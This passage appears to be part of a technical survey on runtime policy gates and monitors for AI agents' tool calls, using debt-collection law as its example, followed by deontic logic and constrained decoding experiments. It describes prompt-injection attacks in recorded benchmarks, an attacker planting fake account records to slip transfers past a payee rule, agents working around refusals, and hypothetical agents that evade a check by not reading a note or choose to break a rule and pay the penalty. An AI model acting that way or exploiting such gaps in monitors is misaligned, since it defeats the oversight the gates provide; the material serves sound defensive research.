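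The service cannot apply the seven-calls rule by itself, because AWS limits each time window to 24 hours. The history also covers only one session, and the program that sends requests to the gateway chooses the session's identifier. Even a limit of two calls a day would therefore fail if the agency opened a new session for each call. To apply the seven-calls rule, the agency still has to count the calls elsewhere and pass in the number, as with plain Cedar.

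Agents can also make several tool calls at once. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 under a limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The choice is harder in debt collection, because Regulation F leaves out calls that never connect. If the log shows six calls and the agent proposes two more at the same moment, a rule that counts completed calls allows both, which makes eight. A rule that counts requests includes calls that never connected, so it can block calls that the regulation allows. The count should include connected calls and any still in progress.

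Rules about history are easy to get wrong. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a copy of Amazon's own announcement, prints seven sample policies for a bank's trading agent, and several do not do what the text describes:

- The agent should lose the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. The printed rule permits trades *unless* there was contact in the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
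- The agent should not trade more than $60,000 in a session. The printed rule adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of from trades.
- The agent should check the market price just before each trade. But another sample permits every trade under $25,000, and one permit is enough. With both rules in force, the agent can make a $20,000 trade without checking the price.

In the third case, each rule looks reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when the bank uses them together. Cedar's analyser was built to find such faults, but InfoQ reports that it does not cover temporal conditions. AWS therefore made Dogwood a separate language, so that customers who need proofs about their rules can stay with plain Cedar.

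### What blocking cannot enforce

All these engines can refuse an action. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only stop a run, it can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". Sistla and colleagues cite this result as a limit on Tether.

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. The eighth call in a week is such a point. Formally, let P be the set of runs that obey the rule. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning *u* such that no run starting with *u* belongs to P. Schneider's result follows because a monitor must decide using only the events so far, and stopping a run rules out every way it might have continued. Any run it rejects must therefore already contain a violation that no later event could undo.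 Otherwise, the monitor may stop a run that could still have obeyed the rule.

A duty to do something eventually, with no deadline, is what computer scientists call a liveness property, not a safety property. However long the agency has failed to answer a letter, it could still answer tomorrow. *Sapien* acknowledges that if an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call and the engine has nothing to block.

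The five-day validation notice is harder to enforce. Because it has a deadline, a run breaks the rule at a definite moment, when the fifth day ends without a notice. The rule is therefore a safety property, and a monitor with a clock can detect the violation. But blocking actions cannot enforce every safety property, and it cannot enforce this one because the violation happens through the passing of time. Stopping the agent on the fifth day would only prevent it from sending the notice.

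The agency can replace the duty with a stricter prohibition that a gate can enforce. For example, the gate could refuse the first call to a consumer until a notice is in the outgoing mail. Mangle's operator for events due within a coming period could test whether a notice is scheduled for the next five days. The stricter rule blocks some calls that the regulation permits, and it still relies on the mailing system to send scheduled notices.

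Monitors can enforce more rules if they can insert actions as well as suppress the agent's. Theorists call these monitors edit automata. Such a monitor would start a five-day timer when the agent discusses a debt, and send the notice itself before the deadline if the agent hasn't. It has to run on its own clock, since the agent may never make another tool call. It also needs the contents of the notice, including the amount of the debt, so if the agency's records show the wrong balance, the monitor would send the consumer the wrong amount. Dogwood's developers plan to add rules about what must eventually happen, but for now the language can only permit or forbid actions.

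A gate could alter an action instead of refusing it, for example by moving a call from 7:30 to 8 a.m. This saves the agent a second attempt, but the gate must report the change to the agent. Otherwise, the agent may tell the consumer to expect the call at the wrong time.

Other rules cannot be checked from the log of a single run. Suppose the agency must not let a consumer's ethnicity affect how often its agent calls. Testing this requires comparing the calls the agent made with those it would have made to a consumer who differed only in ethnicity. Sistla and colleagues exclude such properties, which involve sets of runs, from what Tether can guarantee.

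### Testing temporal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well temporal rules detect attacks in runs that earlier researchers had recorded. Their main sources were AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which steps that look harmless individually cause damage in sequence. They converted the recorded tool calls into logs and checked the logs against five general rules, without running any agent. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

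The rules detected the final harmful step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they detected 70.1% of the successful attacks. But they reported violations in 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. In about half of the successful attacks, the first report came before the final harmful call, early enough for a gate to act.

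Most of this detection did not use history. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, and they could hardly have done so, because the user sends one message at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore amounted to "no transfer", and a list of forbidden words in tool names would have given the same results. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the user stays in the conversation, the user gave permission before the agent changed a record, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect.

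Checking earlier events did help where the recordings contained them. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general rule about money with one that reports only transfers to a payee who does not appear in earlier account data. Reports on harmless runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%.

An attacker could also get around the new rule by writing text in the format of an account record, which the rule accepted as evidence of a known payee. When the researchers added one such line naming the attacker's account, 94% of the transfers that the rule had caught passed as payments to a known payee. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came back in response to a lookup that the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the results on the original runs did not change. A test without an attacker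 would therefore have rated both versions of the rule as equally good. The fix does not help if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

The recordings could not be used to test rules that depend on elapsed time, such as the seven-calls rule, because none of them included the time of each call. Kekatos and colleagues instead tried their timed formulas on short logs they wrote themselves. These tests show that MonPoly applies the formulas correctly, but not how often violations occur or how many false blocks the rules would cause.

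A replay also cannot show what an agent does after a refusal, so it cannot show how much a false block disrupts the task. *Sapien*'s tests with live agents suggest that the disruption varies greatly from task to task. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, where the refused call was often the only way to complete the task, an allowed call followed 17 of 54 refusals, and the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks that had a refusal.

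## Formal analysis: what legal rules demand of the logic

A gate either allows or blocks a proposed call, and Cedar has one kind of rule for each verdict. Legal rules can lead to other kinds of conclusions, such as a presumption of harassment after the eighth phone call in a week, which evidence can rebut, or a new duty that arises when another is broken. Logicians have studied such cases for decades in deontic logic, the branch of logic that covers obligation and permission.

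### Four features of legal rules

Legal prohibitions often have exceptions, and a specific rule normally overrides a general one. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) lists the kinds of statement that a formal version of the EU's AI Act would have to express, and exceptions recur throughout. Article 5, for example, bans real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of several purposes. In Cedar, such an exception has to be written into the prohibition.

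A presumption settles a question until someone produces evidence against it. The seven-calls rule is a presumption of this kind, not a "limit" or "cap", according to CFPB guidance reprinted by Collection Advisor, a trade publication. CFPB (2020) describes the rule's lists of rebutting factors as non-exhaustive, so an engineer cannot encode every factor. The presumption of compliance also covers only call frequency. In one of CFPB's examples, a collector who stays within the permitted frequency still breaks the law by leaving an obscene voicemail.

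Constitutive rules define what counts as what. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic law that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right there if it is safe. A program can tell that this permission is an exception to the ban only if it also has the constitutive rule that turning right counts as proceeding. Regulation F has many rules of this kind. According to ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, calls to the consumer's attorney or to the creditor do not count towards the seven-call limit. If an engineer leaves this rule out, the gate will count those calls and may reach the limit too early.

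A contrary-to-duty obligation arises because someone has broken another duty. For example, the AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and under Article 20 a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The new duty can also fall on someone other than the violator. Under Article 36, when an organisation that assesses AI systems fails in its obligations, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Permit and forbid rules cannot express these duties because they only allow or block proposed actions.

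### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic has a way to represent each of these features. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds unless a reason against it prevails. A theory in this logic consists of:

- facts, such as `consented`
- strict rules, `a → b`, which have no exceptions
- defeasible rules, `a ⇒ b`, under which b normally follows from a
- defeaters, `a ⤳ b`, which can block the conclusion "not b" but cannot establish b
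- priorities, `r > s`, which mean that rule r prevails when it conflicts with rule s

A letter after the arrow marks the kind of conclusion: C for what counts as what, O for an obligation and P for a permission. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. The ban on early and late calls, with its exception for consent, becomes:

```
hours:    outside_hours ⇒O ¬call
consent:  consented     ⇒P call
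consent > hours
```

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define when a conclusion follows. Unless the facts already settle the matter, it has to meet two conditions:

1. At least one rule for the conclusion applies, meaning that everything to the left of its arrow holds. Defeaters do not count.
2. Every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule that does.

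At 7:30 a.m., with the consumer's consent, both rules apply. The prohibition fails the second condition because nothing defeats `consent`. The permission meets that condition because `consent` is stronger than `hours`. The logic therefore derives a permission to call.

If the engineer forgets the priority, each rule blocks the other, so neither the prohibition nor the permission follows. Logicians then call the action weakly permitted, meaning only that no prohibition against it follows. A strong permission has to come from an explicit rule.

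In Cedar, each prohibition needed its own copy of the exception, and forgetting one would cause a false block. Here one consent rule is enough, but it opposes every prohibition on calling, including those it should not lift. Consent to a call at 7:30 does not permit harassment, so the engineer has to add that the harassment ban is stronger than `consent`. Without that priority, the harassment ban no longer follows once the consumer has consented, and a gate that blocks only what the rules provably forbid will miss the violation.

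### Deriving the seven-calls verdict

The presumptions about call frequency need two defeasible rules, and each rebuttal needs a defeater. In the encoding below, `harassing` means that the call would belong to a series made with intent to annoy, abuse or harass.

```
over:      over_limit            ⇒C harassing
within:    within_limits         ⇒C ¬harassing
one_day:   seven_in_one_day      ⤳  harassing
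required:  required_by_other_law ⤳  ¬harassing
ban:       harassing             ⇒O ¬call
```

Suppose that the agent proposes an eighth call on Saturday, and the only fact is `over_limit`. The engine proceeds as follows:

1. The rule `over` applies, so there is a reason to conclude `harassing`.
2. Two rules oppose that conclusion, `within` and `required`. Neither applies, because the facts include neither `within_limits` nor `required_by_other_law`.
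3. The engine concludes `harassing`.
4. The rule `ban` now applies. No rule supports making the call, so the engine concludes that the law forbids it.

Suppose instead that another law requires this eighth call. The defeater `required` now applies, and no stronger rule defeats it, so `harassing` no longer follows. But `¬harassing` does not follow either, because a defeater cannot establish a conclusion and `within` does not apply. With no presumption either way, the question of the collector's intent remains open. The result is the same when the agent proposes a seventh call after already making six that day.

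| Proposed call | `harassing` | `¬harassing` | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth of the week | not proved | proved | presumed to comply |
| Eighth of the week | proved | not proved | presumed to violate |
| Eighth, required by another law | not proved | not proved | open |
| Seventh, all on one day | not proved | not proved | open |

The rules do not determine what a gate should do with an open result. A gate that blocks only provable violations lets the seventh call of the day through, while one that allows only provable compliance refuses both that call and the one that another law requires. A gate with a third outcome, like the request for confirmation in *Agentao*, can pass both cases to a person.

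An engineer can account for evidence of intent without changing the existing rules. Suppose a manager has written that the calls are meant to wear the consumer down. A new rule, `written_intent ⇒C harassing`, with priority over `within` and `required`, makes even the third call of the week a violation.

This encoding simplifies the law by treating the listed factors as defeaters, which always rebut a presumption. According to the CFPB, these factors *may* rebut one. Someone still has to judge whether there is enough evidence before setting the fact.

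### The cost of a derivation

Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute every obligation and permission in a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. The size is the number of rules plus the number of times conditions and conclusions occur in them, which is 15 for the five rules above. A gate could therefore evaluate thousands of such rules before each call.

The result holds only for propositional theories, which have no variables. A rule about "any consumer and any debt" has variables, so a program must first make a copy of the rule for each consumer and debt. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) describes a related logic in which drawing conclusions takes linear time without variables but exponential time in general. Maher notes in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that with full first-order logic the problem is only recursively enumerable,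 so a program can eventually confirm any conclusion that follows but may run forever on one that does not.

A gate can mostly avoid this problem because each call concerns one consumer and usually one debt, so it needs only one copy of each rule. The logic also does no arithmetic, so another component has to count the calls and supply `over_limit`. A monitor such as MonPoly could do this.

### Chisholm's paradox

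Logicians did not start with defeasible rules. In standard deontic logic, O p means that p holds in every ideal world. Two of its principles look harmless:

- If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- If p ought to be, then it is not the case that "not p" ought to be.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic cannot handle an ordinary set of instructions about what to do after a breach. Suppose that a debt collector's handbook contains the first three of these statements, and the fourth describes what happened:

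1. The validation notice ought to state the correct balance: `O c`.
2. It ought to be that, if the balance is correct, the agency sends no correction: `O(c → ¬s)`.
3. If the balance is wrong, the agency ought to send a correction: `¬c → O s`.
4. The balance is wrong: `¬c`.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that the agency ought not to send a correction, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to send one. The second principle rules out having both duties, so the four statements are contradictory, even though the handbook is sensible. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker built on this logic would conclude that every action is both obligatory and forbidden.

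Moving the "ought" in statement 2 or statement 3 removes the contradiction, but the changed instruction then adds nothing to the handbook. If statement 3 becomes `O(¬c → s)`, it follows from statement 1, because "if ¬c, then s" is true whenever c is true. By the same reasoning, statement 1 implies that the agency ought to burn its files if the balance is wrong. If statement 2 becomes `c → O ¬s`, it follows from the fact that the balance is wrong.

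Lawniczak and Benzmüller put Article 20 of the AI Act into Chisholm's form. Their version includes the rule that a provider whose system complies must not take corrective action. They acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" might be a better reading, and on that reading the contradiction disappears. Article 20 is therefore better evidence that real statutes contain duties triggered by a breach than that they contain the full paradox.

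For such duties they used a dyadic logic, which has a separate operator for "obligatory given that" and distinguishes ideal duties from those that apply in the actual situation. They encoded selected duties from the Act in the proof assistant Isabelle, and its automated tools reasoned about them correctly. But when they encoded a logic that also covers time and who performs an action, the software could not find a model to confirm that the logic was consistent.

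A duty that applies after a breach differs from an exception. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, illustrate the difference with a puzzle about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence. If there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The location by the sea is an exception that removes the ban. Painting the fence white is the best option left once the ban has been broken, but the fence is still a violation. If an engineer encodes the second rule as "no fence unless it is white", the encoding permits white fences anywhere. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) avoids the confusion by using two separate rankings of situations, one by how exceptional they are and one by how far they fall short of the ideal.

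### Chains of duty and compensation

Governatori and Rotolo introduced an operator, written ⊗, for duties that make up for a breach. The formula `a ⊗ b` means that a is obligatory and that, if a does not happen, b becomes obligatory and compensates for the failure. Governatori and colleagues use it for a contract with rising interest:

```
invoice ⇒O pay_in_7_days ⊗ pay_5%_interest ⊗ pay_10%_interest
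```

A customer who misses the seven-day deadline owes 5% interest, and if she fails to pay that, she owes 10%. If she then pays the full amount with 10% interest, she has complied with the contract, although less well than if she had paid on time. If the contract were encoded as three separate rules instead of a chain, she would have broken two rules and obeyed one, so the logic would classify her case as non-compliant. Governatori and colleagues consider this the wrong legal result.

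At runtime, the formal definition can derive a duty too early, because it moves to the next duty in the chain if the facts contain no record that the previous one was fulfilled. On the third day after the invoice, there is no record of payment, so the logic already derives the duty to pay 5% interest, even though the deadline hasn't passed. The program around it must wait until the deadline has passed. Even then, a payment that nobody entered in the system will look like a breach.

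Some responses to a breach do not compensate for it. Article 20 requires corrective action, but that duty alone does not excuse having sold the system. It is even more doubtful that penalties compensate for a breach. Governatori and colleagues encode an Australian ban on unlicensed credit business as a chain that ends in a civil penalty of 2,000 units. An agent that treated the end of every chain as acceptable could decide to break the law and pay the penalty. So a gate should enforce the first duty in a chain and use the rest only to work out what the company owes after a breach.

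### Duties with a deadline and duties to maintain a state

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of obligation by how they relate to time. A maintenance obligation must be met at every moment while it is in force. Most prohibitions are of this kind, including the ban on calls outside permitted hours. An achievement obligation must be met at least once during its period, so a single notice satisfies the duty to send a validation notice within five days.

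*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines duties with deadlines so that any lapse violates a maintenance obligation, but an achievement obligation is violated only if it is still unmet when the period ends. This works for a single deadline but fails when a duty repeats, because a payment is obligatory only if no new violation of the same norm occurs before the payment's deadline. A tenant who is going to miss the May rent would therefore have no duty yet to pay for June.

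The start of the period matters too. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) points out that an act from before the duty began can wrongly satisfy a deadline rule. If the agency sent this consumer a notice about another debt last year, a rule that checks for "a notice to this consumer by day five" will count that notice as compliance. The rule needs to specify the debt and the date the duty began.

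### The dispute over temporal logic

The formulas that MonPoly checks can express deadlines and counts, but Governatori argues that temporal logic might not be suitable for the rest of the law. His argument concerns linear temporal logic, in which G p means that p holds from now on and F p means that p holds at some point from now on.

His basic objection is that temporal logic misrepresents what happens when someone breaks a rule. A legal prohibition stays in force even when someone breaks it, because the duty to make amends depends on it. But if the prohibition is written as "always not A", it is false of any run of events in which A happens. A rule requiring amends would have the condition "always not A, and A", which can never be true, so the rule would never apply.

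He then describes a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the breach of section 1. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it broke section 3 by collecting the medical information. About a dozen legal professionals, from company lawyers to high court judges, all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

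Governatori translates the act into temporal logic with A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for the court order and D for collecting medical information:

```
N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
N2: C → F A
N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
N4: F A → F D
```

Here ⊗ means that either A never happens, or A happens and B happens at the same time or later. The company's conduct satisfies all four formulas, so under them it has obeyed the law. N1 holds because the company destroyed the information. N2 does not apply because there was no court order. N3 restricts only those who never collect personal information, and this company collected some. N4 holds because the company also collected medical information.

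Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. N2 expresses "A is permitted" as "A will eventually happen", which means something completely different. They give a formula that correctly describes every illegal run:

```
F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))
```

The formula is true of a run if, at some point, there is no court order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information and never destroys it. Two more formulas are true of the fully compliant runs and the runs with a compensated breach, respectively. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three.

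This reply refutes the claim that temporal logic cannot express the act. Governatori had already conceded this in his conclusion, where he writes that only one particular translation fails. He still objects that a person must work out which runs are legal before writing formulas to match, so all the legal reasoning happens outside the logic. The formula for illegal runs supports this objection. Section 3 mentions permission to collect personal information, but the formula mentions only the court order, because Alechina and colleagues worked out for themselves that the two amount to the same thing.

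The difference would show up if the legislature amended the act to also allow collection of personal information with the person's consent. In defeasible deontic logic, one new permission rule with its priority is enough, because the rule for section 3 refers to the permission itself. In the temporal version, someone has to notice that section 3 has changed too and rewrite that part of the formula. Neufeld similarly points out that such manual translation invites human error. A monitor that checks a fixed set of rules, though, needs only the formula by Alechina and colleagues and a deadline for destroying the data.

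### When every option breaks a rule

When a gate blocks a call, the agent can usually comply with the law by doing nothing. But suppose another law requires the agency to call a consumer by the end of Thursday, and she has said that she cannot be disturbed on Thursdays. If Thursday arrives and the agency has not yet called, the agent will break a rule whether or not it calls. A gate that checks only the ban will block the call and so cause the agency to miss the deadline.

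Neufeld and colleagues designed their normative supervisor to handle such conflicts. It works alongside an agent that learns by trial and error. At each step, it translates the current situation into facts and passes them, with the rules, to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. It also adds the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take one action forbids all the others. It then removes every action that breaks a rule. If no actions are left, a "lesser evil" component scores them all by how much of the rule set they violate, and the supervisor recommends those that violate the least.

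In 2022 Neufeld used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish an agent learning a version of Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points, but the rules required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", and constitutive rules defined what that meant. The agent learned to behave as it would under a direct ban on eating ghosts. So an agent can learn from a rule stated through a definition, at least in a small game where the program always has the ghosts' positions.

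*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) addresses conflicts between rules in which the agent is unsure of the facts. Each rule has a weight. For each action, the agent totals the weights of the rules it would violate in the worst case its beliefs allow, then picks the action with the lowest total. In the paper's example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind, and the car does not know whether there is a cyclist to its right. The car should move right to let the vehicle pass (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2).

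| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there is none | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car stays where it is. If there is no cyclist, this choice is wrong given the actual facts but right given what the car believed. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two standards agree under certain conditions, mainly that every rule depends only on the agent's own beliefs and that those beliefs are true. One such rule is "Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". Under the same conditions, finding the best action reduces to weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers, although no known method solves every case quickly.

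Legal rules often depend on more than what the agent believes. Regulation F covers times that the collector knows or *should know* are inconvenient, and Article 20 of the AI Act covers providers who "have reason to consider" that their system does not conform to the Act. If the agent never read the creditor's note about Thursdays, it has no belief that they are inconvenient, but the law still holds the collector responsible. An encoded rule that refers only to the agent's beliefs would let the agent pass the check by not reading the note.

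Another difficulty is that statutes rarely supply weights. If weights are simply added, enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Hatschka and colleagues allow rules to have levels instead, so that no number of lower-level violations outweighs a higher-level one. In their version of Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but a child needs to go to hospital, and the emergency has the higher level. Someone still has to rank the rules, and a car's designers must do this in advance because the car has to choose within seconds. A debt collector's agent can usually wait and refer the conflict to a person.

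### Whether two kinds of rule are enough

One can accept most of this and still prefer a simple gate that only permits or forbids, because the gate has to decide only whether this call may go ahead now. Governatori himself describes how to write an exception into a prohibition by adding the condition that the exception does not apply. A company can replace the rebuttable presumption with a fixed limit of seven calls and accept some false blocks. Ordinary case-management software can track the duties that follow a breach, which a gate could not enforce by blocking anyway. Cedar's analyser can prove that a revision permits nothing new. The case for richer logics rests mostly on puzzles, Pac-Man and encoded passages of statutes, not on trials against simpler gates.

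The objection is strong for a short, stable list of prohibitions like the calling-hours rule. In principle, it also applies to any defeasible theory without variables. The facts completely determine such a theory's conclusions, so an engineer could write permit and forbid rules that give the same verdict in every case, provided they classify each case the theory leaves open as either permitted or forbidden.

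Such rules are hard to keep correct as the law changes. Each exception is repeated in several prohibitions, and an amendment to one section can change the meaning of another, as it would in Governatori's privacy act. A Cedar rule cannot refer to what another rule permits, so the gate would have to query Cedar about whether the company may collect personal information, then include the result in a second request about medical information. A compliance officer also cannot tell from a fixed limit that an eighth call might be lawful or a seventh unlawful.

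A company could keep the defeasible version as its master copy, generate the gate's permit and forbid rules from it, and regenerate them after each amendment. The gate would remain simple enough to analyse, and lawyers could compare the master copy with the statute section by section. The company would also have to check the program that generates the rules, since an error there would put the wrong rules into the gate even if the master copy were right.

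## Experiments on constrained decoding

Constrained decoding applies rules while the model is choosing a tool call's tokens, so the model cannot write some calls. The rules must be written as a grammar or schema that describes the permitted text. Most experiments use small open models, whose token probabilities researchers can change directly.

### How masking works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder picks one. Suppose the debt-collection agent's dialler accepts only four time zones: `America/New_York`, `America/Chicago`, `America/Denver` and `America/Los_Angeles`. A constrained decoder enforces this list as follows:

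1. Before generation starts, the engine turns the schema into an automaton. Each state records how far the output has got, such as "in the time-zone field, after `America/`".
2. At each step, the engine finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. After `America/`, the token `Den` could, but `Paris` could not.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking.
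4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the decoder picks from them.
5. The automaton moves to its next state.

Let P(t | x) be the model's probability for token t after the text x. The masked probability is:

```
M(t | x) = P(t | x) · v(xt) / Σᵤ P(u | x) · v(xu)
```

Here v(xt) is 1 if at least one valid output begins with x followed by t, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

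A finite automaton is enough for a flat record, but brackets nested to any depth require a parser that tracks which ones are still open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that reads the unfinished text and returns the allowed tokens. The model's tokens also don't always match the grammar's symbols. For example, one token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a comma. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that accuracy can drop significantly if the engine handles this mismatch badly.

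### How masking distorts probabilities

The mask removes a token only if no valid output can follow it, so it keeps a token even when the model is unlikely to follow it with a valid output. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. Its continuation has a 1% chance of being valid after A and a 100% chance after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid continuation | Both together | Share with masking | Share among valid outputs |
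| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 0.009 / 0.109 = 8.3% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 / 0.109 = 91.7% |

Masking allows both tokens, so masked decoding picks A 90% of the time and then forces a continuation to which the model assigned a very low probability. The last column gives the model's distribution conditioned on validity. A program could sample from this distribution by generating outputs without the mask and discarding the invalid ones, but here it would need about nine attempts for each valid output.

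Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with a real model. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time when unconstrained. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

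The exact correction replaces v(xt) in the formula with c(xt), the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that point without constraints. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, uses the mask's values of 0 and 1 as its initial estimates of c. After each sample, it calculates how much probability the masks removed and lowers the estimates to match. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the right values.

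ASAp can take a very long time to correct the bias that masking introduces. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some the distribution had barely improved by the end. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples, while ordinary masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because the mask's bias happened to favour the right answer. ASAp doesn't help an agent that needs only one tool call, because its first sample is the same as with ordinary masking.

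A faster method learns the correction in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and trained a small model to predict c from the parser's state and the candidate token. By a standard distance measure, the method's output distribution was four to five times closer to the target than that of plain masking. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The training must be repeated for each grammar and each language model, which takes minutes. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself to make the correction, keeping the mask on during training and rewarding complete outputs.

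### Speed and schema support

Most tool interfaces describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying a record's fields and their permitted values. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding engines on them and on the standard's official test suite, which has 45 categories of features.

| Engine | Time per token | Valid output, function-call schemas | Valid output, schemas with 100–500 fields | Test categories where invalid output got through |
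| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4 ms | 90% | 13% | – |
| Guidance | 6.4 ms | 96% | 41% | 1 |
| Llama.cpp | 30.0 ms | 95% | 39% | 7 |
| Outlines | 30.3 ms | 95% | 3% | 8 |
| XGrammar | – | 93% | 28% | 38 |
| OpenAI | – | 89% | 9% | – |

The times are medians for function-call schemas. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it can skip the model wherever the schema determines the next text, such as a field name. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a function-call schema. XGrammar ran on different software, so its times are not comparable. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. OpenAI's figures come from its own model, and the others in those two columns come from a small Llama model. The benchmark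 belongs to the Guidance project, whose engine scored best on most measures.

The last column matters most for a checker. XGrammar accepted nearly all the features in the test suite but often failed to enforce them. OpenAI's service rejected most of the large schemas, but its output was always valid for those it accepted. If the dialler's schema limits a field to ten digits and the engine ignores that limit, the guarantee no longer covers the field, and nobody gets an error message. A program should therefore still validate the finished call against the schema, which takes very little time.

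### Whether format rules lower answer quality

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a long argument by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. The strictest settings did the most harm on reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where a short list of permitted answers rules out many errors. Will Kurt, who worked at the company behind Outlines, replied that the study had used poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues reran three of the disputed tasks with his prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all four constrained-decoding engines they tried matched or beat unconstrained generation. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

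*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it, which earlier experiments had combined, by running the same prompt with and without a mask. Across six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on competition mathematics when OpenAI's service enforced XML, although enforcing JSON did no harm there.

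Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask itself does no harm at all. Their proof fixes the prompt and the model's reasoning and looks at how the mask changes the probability of the final answer y:

```
M(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)
```

Each Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step. No Z can exceed 1, so a correct answer that the schema permits never becomes less likely. In tests on eleven open models, masking consistently matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from building knowledge of the answer into the schema. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four names, and the schema required exactly four letters.

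The proof is consistent with the distortion in the earlier example. Valid outputs that start with B have a total probability of 10% with or without the mask, but this would rise to 91.7% if the program discarded invalid outputs and retried until it got a valid one. Masking is therefore at least as good as a single unconstrained attempt, but it can be much worse than repeated attempts.

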